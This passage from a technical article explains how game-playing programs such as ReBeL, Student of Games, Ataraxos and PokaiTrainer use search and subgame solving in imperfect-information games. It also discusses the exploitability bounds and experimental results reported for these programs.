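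CFR still needs values for the current pass. ReBeL estimates them from two successive averages, where v̄ₜ is the network's value for a hand after t passes:

vₜ = t·v̄ₜ − (t − 1)·v̄ₜ₋₁

If a hand's value rises from 0.50 after nine passes to 0.52 after ten, the estimate for the tenth pass is 10 × 0.52 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.70. The estimate would be exact if the values of the underlying situations stayed the same from pass to pass, but they can change when play continues beyond the tree. Brown and colleagues did not prove that the method approaches an equilibrium, but it approached one in every version of the turn endgame they tested.

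Brown and colleagues also trained a hold'em program with the original search, the version covered by the proof. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb/h, while the program with the modified search won by 9 ± 4. Against Slumbot it won by 39 ± 6, compared with 45 ± 5 for the modified version. The choice of search made a measurable difference in matches, but nobody has measured how it affected exploitability in the full game. Outside researchers cannot easily do so, because the team released only the code for liar's dice, partly out of concern that people would use the poker program to cheat.

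### Student of Games and its growing tree

ReBeL's search tree has a fixed shape, which suits poker because a betting round has a natural end. Chess has no such stopping points, and a chess program does better by looking many moves ahead along a few promising lines. *Student of Games* (*Science Advances*, 2023) describes a program that uses one algorithm for both kinds of game. It plays chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive who moves mostly in secret.

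Its search method is called growing-tree CFR. The tree starts with the current public state and the states that can directly follow it. The program then alternates between two phases:

- It runs CFR on the tree, using a network to estimate the value of each hand at the edge.
- It simulates play from the top of the tree to decide where to extend it. For each simulation, it draws a possible deal from the players' ranges and chooses actions until it leaves the tree, then adds the new public state it has reached.

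The program chooses simulated actions partly from the current CFR strategy and partly by a rule that favors moves that look promising or have seldom been tried, so the tree grows deepest where play is likely to go. The settings control the number of simulations per decision and the number of CFR passes per simulation. A chess-like game benefits from many simulations, while poker needs many passes on a smaller tree to get the probabilities right.

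The program learns from self-play games and from separately solving situations that came up during search. When a search evaluates the network at a public belief state, the program can save that state and solve it later with a new search. The result becomes a training example, and the new search produces more states to solve. *Student of Games* calls this sound self-play. Like ReBeL's choice of a random pass, this method trains the network on the ranges needed for solving, including ranges that would not occur in good play.

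Unlike ReBeL, Student of Games plays with a resolving gadget. It keeps limits on the opponent's values from one decision to the next, as DeepStack does, so it doesn't have to use the same amount of search in play as in training.

Its main theorem gives a bound for a game with one initial search and D later ones:

exploitability ≤ (5D + 2)·(Fε + NU√(A/T))

Here ε is the error in the network's values, F measures the size of the trees' edges, and N is the number of information sets inside a tree. T is the number of CFR passes, A is the largest number of actions at any decision, and U is the largest possible difference in value between two strategies. More passes on the same tree lower the second term, as in DeepStack's bound.

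Growing the tree can worsen the bound before improving it, because a larger tree has more decisions inside it, which raises N, and may have a larger edge, which raises F. Once the tree covers everything that can follow, F is zero and the network's errors no longer matter.

### More search with the same network

The experiments in *Student of Games* separate the effect of search from that of training more clearly than ReBeL's do. The researchers took networks from a single training run and measured exploitability in Leduc hold'em and a small version of Scotland Yard with different numbers of simulations per decision. They repeated each measurement with 50 random seeds because the growth of the search tree depends on chance.

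Exploitability fell as training continued. At the same stage of training, it also fell with more simulations, so the extra search must have caused that improvement. Searching longer can therefore compensate somewhat for a partly trained network.

Extra simulations may help less in a larger game than they do in Leduc. Leduc's 936 information sets belong to only 186 public decision points, because the players can hold several different cards at each one. If each simulation adds one public state, 100 simulations could cover more than half of the game from the first decision, and nearly all of what remains from a later one. The program would then rely on real payoffs for much of its search. No-limit hold'em has far too many public states for this, so the network still supplies most of the values even with extra simulations.

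In hold'em, Student of Games beat LBR by 434 ± 9 mbb/h when LBR could only fold or call. DeepStack beat LBR by 428 ± 87 mbb/h with the same settings, so the two programs did about equally well. ReBeL's figure of 881 comes from different settings and is not comparable. Despite these results, the exploitability of all three programs in hold'em remains unknown.

Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/h. The paper's text describes the ± 3 as a 95% interval and its results table gives it as one standard error, but the win is statistically significant either way. ReBeL won by more, 45 mbb/h, but it was designed for two-player games with hidden information, while Student of Games also had to work in chess and Go. The programs differ in their networks, training and search, so the 38 mbb/h gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

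## One trained network with and without search

Student of Games always searches at least a little, so its experiments compare more search with less. Kubicek and colleagues compared one trained network's play with and without search. Their search, which they call test-time reinforcement learning, continues the network's training during play. Before each action, the program spends a few seconds training on the current situation. The starting network and the learning algorithm are the same in both cases, so any difference in exploitability must come from the extra training.

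The algorithm is Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), a policy-gradient method that, like MMPO, pulls the strategy toward a reference strategy, or magnet. RNaD does this by changing the payoffs. When a player chooses an action more often than the magnet does, RNaD subtracts a small penalty from that player's payoff and adds it to the opponent's.

### Practicing from the current situation

Kubíček, Neil Burch and Lisý had added search to policy networks in 2024. According to Kubíček and colleagues, that method trained extra components to help construct the subgame, then solved it with CFR. The method becomes impractical when a subgame has too many states to list. The newer program generates one possible situation at a time, plays it to the end against itself, and updates a copy of its network from the result, without ever constructing the subgame.

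For unsafe solving, the program generates situations as if both players had followed the blueprint so far. For safe solving, it has to imitate the resolving gadget, in which the opponent can take a fixed payoff instead of entering the subgame. A small temporary network makes that choice for the opponent. Each practice game has four steps:

1. A learned model generates a situation that fits the public information, including the opponent's hidden cards.
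2. The program plays both sides to the end with its current strategy. The result is an estimate of what continuing is worth to the opponent.
3. The temporary network becomes more likely to continue with those cards if this estimate is above the fixed payoff, and more likely to stop if it is below.
4. The program updates its main network, multiplying the update by the probability that the opponent continues.

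Suppose the fixed payoff for one of the opponent's hands is 4 chips. If the opponent currently wins 5 by continuing, the temporary network learns to continue, and practice games with that hand have their full effect on the main network until it finds a better defense. If continuing wins only 3, the temporary network learns to stop and take the 4, and practice games with that hand hardly change the main network.

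The program sets the fixed payoff to the blueprint's estimate of the hand's value when both players follow the blueprint. Using this estimate weakens the guarantee of safe solving, as similar estimates do in DeepStack and Libratus.

The model that generates situations is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It writes out a sequence of actions, including the deal, that could have led to the current situation. For the gadget, these samples must not depend on the opponent's earlier choices. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common, and the opponent would have made the observed bet with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. Ordinary self-play would then produce four strong hands for every weak one. Training therefore weights each example by one over the probability of the opponent's actions, here 1.25 for strong hands and 5 for weak ones, which makes the two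 equally common again.

Later searches in the same game start from the weights the previous search produced, because the gadget's guarantee holds only if the program stays consistent with its earlier decisions. The model of hidden states also keeps training, so that it reflects the changed strategy. After each game, the program resets its network to the blueprint. In early experiments without the reset, practice in one subgame made play worse in others because all situations share the same weights.

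### How a fixed reference strategy limits the damage

A pull toward the blueprint makes unsafe solving less dangerous. Kubicek and colleagues proved a limit on the damage when the magnet stays fixed throughout the search. Let ε be the NashConv of the magnet strategies, α the strength of the pull and R the largest payoff in the game. After solving the game with the pull,

NashConv ≤ ε + R·√(4ε/α)

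The proof first bounds how far the strategies can move from the magnet. The two players can gain at most ε in total by leaving the magnet, and the pull toward it lowers their payoff by α for each unit of KL, so the total KL between the new strategies and the magnet is at most ε/α. A strategy that changes only a little can't become much more exploitable.

As an example, suppose both players' blueprint in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock 33% of the time, paper 34% and scissors 33%. An opponent who always plays scissors wins 0.01 per round, so the NashConv is 0.02. With a pull of 0.2, the strength used in the experiments, the bound is

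0.02 + 1 × √(4 × 0.02/0.2) ≈ 0.65

This is a NashConv, so average exploitability can rise from 0.01 to at most about 0.33. The bound is very loose here, since the exact solution of the game with the pull has an exploitability of about 0.003, lower than the blueprint's. The possible rise scales with the square root of the blueprint's NashConv, so reducing that NashConv by a factor of 100 reduces the possible rise only by a factor of ten.

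The theorem requires the program to re-solve the whole game and reach the exact equilibrium of the game with the pull. The proof also describes a strategy by probabilities over complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas a network gives separate probabilities at each decision. If the program solves only a subgame under a fixed belief, the bound applies only inside that subgame, and exploitability in the full game can rise by more than the bound.

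Rock-paper-scissors also shows how the pull helps when a player searches alone, believing that the opponent follows the blueprint. Scissors looks best by a small margin. Without a pull, the player always chooses scissors, which has an exploitability of 1. With a pull of 0.2 toward the blueprint, the player chooses rock 31.4% of the time, paper 34.0% and scissors 34.7%, and exploitability rises from 0.01 to only 0.026.

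Kubicek and colleagues found the same pattern in rock-paper-scissors and biased matching pennies, starting from networks with an exploitability below 0.02. With a fixed magnet, unsafe solving stayed near the equilibrium. When the magnet followed the changing strategy, as it does in normal training, the network gradually moved to an exploitable best response. With the gadget, exploitability rose at first because the temporary network starts with random weights, then settled slightly above the blueprint's.

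### Searching only what one player knows

In poker, a subgame includes every pair of hands the two players might hold, which is at most about 1.6 million. Other games have far more hidden information. In dark chess, players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces, and *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) estimates that a player may have to consider 10 million positions. Including every position that the opponent might consider possible in each of those could bring the total to 10^14 or more.

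Knowledge-limited subgame solving can keep only the positions that the searching player considers possible. The program treats its own strategy everywhere else as fixed. This makes the search much smaller, but the program may overcorrect by making the same correction separately in many situations.

Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a version of matching pennies. Player 1 sees a random number from 1 to 100, which has no effect on the payoffs. Both players then choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 1's blueprint is to choose heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so player 2 can win 0.04 per round by always choosing heads.

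If the number is 7, the search changes only what player 1 does with a 7. Always choosing tails with that number lowers the frequency of heads across all numbers to about 51.5%, which makes the strategy less exploitable. But the program would make the same change with every other number, so it always chooses tails, and its exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1. The ratio between these two exploitabilities can be larger when there are more numbers.

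One way to make the method safe is to store each solution permanently in the blueprint and use it only in later games. Each new search then takes the earlier corrections into account, and exploitability never rises. Test-time reinforcement learning cannot do this yet because it resets its weights, and the program cannot keep a local change without affecting its play elsewhere.

Knowledge-limited solving always reduced exploitability in the practical medium-sized games that Zhang and Sandholm tested, even without such precautions. They don't expect it to improve on existing methods in hold'em, where the complete set of hands is already manageable.

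### One update per decision

The program can also limit how much it changes its strategy. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) proposed a search that changes the strategy at the current decision just as one more training step would. The program samples hidden states that fit what it knows, tries each legal action in each state, and plays the rest of the game with its stored strategy. It then averages the results and makes one update with magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the method behind MMPO.

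For example, suppose the stored strategy chooses between two actions equally often, and the first is worth 0.2 more in the simulations. With a step size of 1 and no pull toward a magnet, the update multiplies the first action's probability relative to the second by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, so the program chooses it 55% of the time. A search that took the best action would choose it every time.

Sokota and colleagues proved that small updates of a related kind never make play worse in fully cooperative games. They had only experimental evidence that repeated MMD updates approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They tested the search in two small games by training an opponent to exploit each player, which gives lower bounds on exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

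| Player | Abrupt dark Hex, 3 × 3 | Phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 74 | 78 |
| Random play with search | 50 | 50 |
| MMD network, 1 million training steps, no search | 34 | 37 |
| MMD network, 10 million training steps, no search | 20 | 15 |

Search made random play much harder to exploit, although it used only ten sampled states at a time. The trained networks without search were still harder to exploit than random play with search. Sokota and colleagues also added search to the network trained for 1 million steps, which tended to improve its match results. They did not measure the effect on that network's exploitability, because training a best response against a slower player would have required too much computation.

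The best-known program with this kind of search is Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, a board wargame in which players cannot see the identities of each other's pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that it is far stronger than the best humans and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that the system also beat top players at other strategy games.

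Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed and could look for weaknesses throughout the series. The match therefore tests exploitability somewhat better than one against an opponent who isn't looking for weaknesses. But 20 games gave him little time to find a flaw, and he could not inspect the strategy. The match also doesn't show how much search contributed. DeepNash, an earlier program trained with RNaD, had reached expert level without search, but the two programs differ in other ways too.

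### Exploitability of weak and strong networks

Kubicek and colleagues compared four kinds of search in games where they could calculate exploitability exactly. One used the resolving gadget. Two used unsafe solving with a fixed magnet, one over all publicly possible states and the other over only those the searching player considered possible. The fourth was the single-update search from Ataraxos, which used extra time to collect more simulations for that update.

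The games were Leduc hold'em, Goofspiel with five cards each, and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board with one ship of length two. For each game, the researchers saved one network from near the start of training, one from the middle, and the least exploitable one that training produced. They expect that networks for large games will usually resemble the middle one.

The exploitability measurement required the searching program's complete strategy, so the search was run at every decision in the game, starting from the beginning because later searches depend on earlier ones. The results were then combined into one strategy. Each search lasted 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and the process was repeated with five random seeds.

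All four methods reduced exploitability when the network was highly exploitable before search. The gadget helped these networks most, and Kubicek and colleagues call the improvement substantial. But with the strongest networks in Leduc and Goofspiel, the gadget seemed to raise exploitability slightly, even with the longer search times. The results appear in graphs, so the direction of these changes is clearer than their exact size.

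The rise doesn't contradict the safety theorem for resolving, which assumes exact payoffs and an exact solution. The researchers suggest that the searches may have been too short to reach an equilibrium, so errors from earlier subgames could build up in later ones. They also point to noise in the practice games from the estimated stopping payoffs, the generated hidden states and the random course of play. A network close to equilibrium has little left to gain, so even small errors can outweigh any improvement.

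The gadget's advantage with weak networks was unexpected, because unsafe solving often does better when CFR solves the subgame. Kubicek and colleagues think the fixed magnet may be part of the reason, since it keeps unsafe solving close to the blueprint even when the blueprint is bad. RNaD also tends to keep every action's probability above zero. This may steer it toward the better equilibria of the gadget, as equilibrium refinement does by forcing the opponent to continue with a small probability.

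This is the most direct evidence about what search adds to a neural network's stored strategy. It shows that search can lower a partly trained network's exploitability, and that the benefit can disappear once the network is good enough. But these games are so small that a network can come close to an equilibrium during training. In no-limit hold'em, no one knows whether any trained network is close enough for search to stop helping.

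### Matches in larger games

For larger games, Kubicek and colleagues could only compare match results. They used Goofspiel with ten cards each and Battleship on 7 × 7 and 10 × 10 boards. The searching program had 10 or 30 seconds per decision. Its opponent was a network from a separate training run that spent the same amount of extra time on ordinary training from the start of the game. The equal time makes the comparison fairer, because the searching program did not win simply by using more computation.

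With search, the program won more than 80% of its Battleship games. The single-update search gave only a small improvement there, and the three longer searches all did better. More time helped the searches over all publicly possible states but seemed to make the knowledge-limited search worse.

Unsafe solving often beat the gadget in these matches, although the gadget had done better in the exploitability tests with weak networks. The researchers suggest that multiplying the gadget's updates by the probability of continuing slows its learning. The games and networks also differed between the two experiments, so the reversal does not show that unsafe solving was more exploitable in the larger games. The slowest tests on the larger Battleship board included only about 300 games, which gives a measured win rate near 50% a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points.

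### How the program plays its solution

A search produces a probability for each action, and the program still has to choose one. In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) measured how much this choice can affect exploitability. PokaiTrainer plays the official two-against-two format of competitive Pokémon. Both players choose their moves at the same time, each from hundreds of combinations, and cannot see some of the other team's characteristics or which Pokémon are in reserve. The program adapts the Student of Games method and uses CFR to solve a small subgame at each decision.

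The program's strength depends heavily on search. After the first of 32 rounds of self-play, its network won 42% of games without search and 73% with search against a separately trained PPO network. Training also mattered. An earlier network that had only learned to imitate human games won 19.5% of games against the final network when both used the same search.

Yu tested the solutions by calculating how much a best response could gain inside the subgames the program had solved, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. To act on a solution, the program can follow the full probabilities, always take the most likely action, or sharpen the probabilities by squaring and rescaling them, which turns a 60–40 choice into about 69–31.

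Yu also ran a version of local best response in complete games. This opponent has access to the program's action probabilities and to which Pokémon it has in reserve, but not to the action it is about to sample. A win rate of 50% means that the opponent found nothing to exploit. The last column shows results with CFR replaced by decoupled UCT, a search method that is not designed to find an equilibrium. Each win rate is based on 256 games and has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 percentage points.

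| How the program chooses | Best response's gain in the subgame, CFR | Local best response's wins, CFR | Local best response's wins, decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.0004 | 49.6% | 83.6% |
| Sharpened probabilities | 0.032 | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Most likely action | 0.117 | 77.7% | 74.6% |

Always taking the most likely action made the CFR solution almost 300 times as exploitable inside the subgame. In biased matching pennies, doing the same with the exact equilibrium means always choosing heads, which has an exploitability of 2/3.

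Decoupled UCT won 51.7% of 2,048 games against CFR, which is consistent with equal strength, but it was far more exploitable than CFR when both followed their full probabilities. Yu used the most likely action when comparing versions of PokaiTrainer, because those opponents did not adapt. Against people online, Yu used the sharpened probabilities.

The 0.0004 figure means that CFR solved its subgames almost exactly, but it is not an estimate of PokaiTrainer's exploitability in the full game. Local best response used the program's own estimates of each action's value and chose only from the actions in the subgame, so it could not find weaknesses caused by omitted moves or by errors in the value network, which was too optimistic early in a battle. In games against people, the program's list of likely replies included the opponent's actual combination of moves on only 64% of the turns that Yu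 could check.
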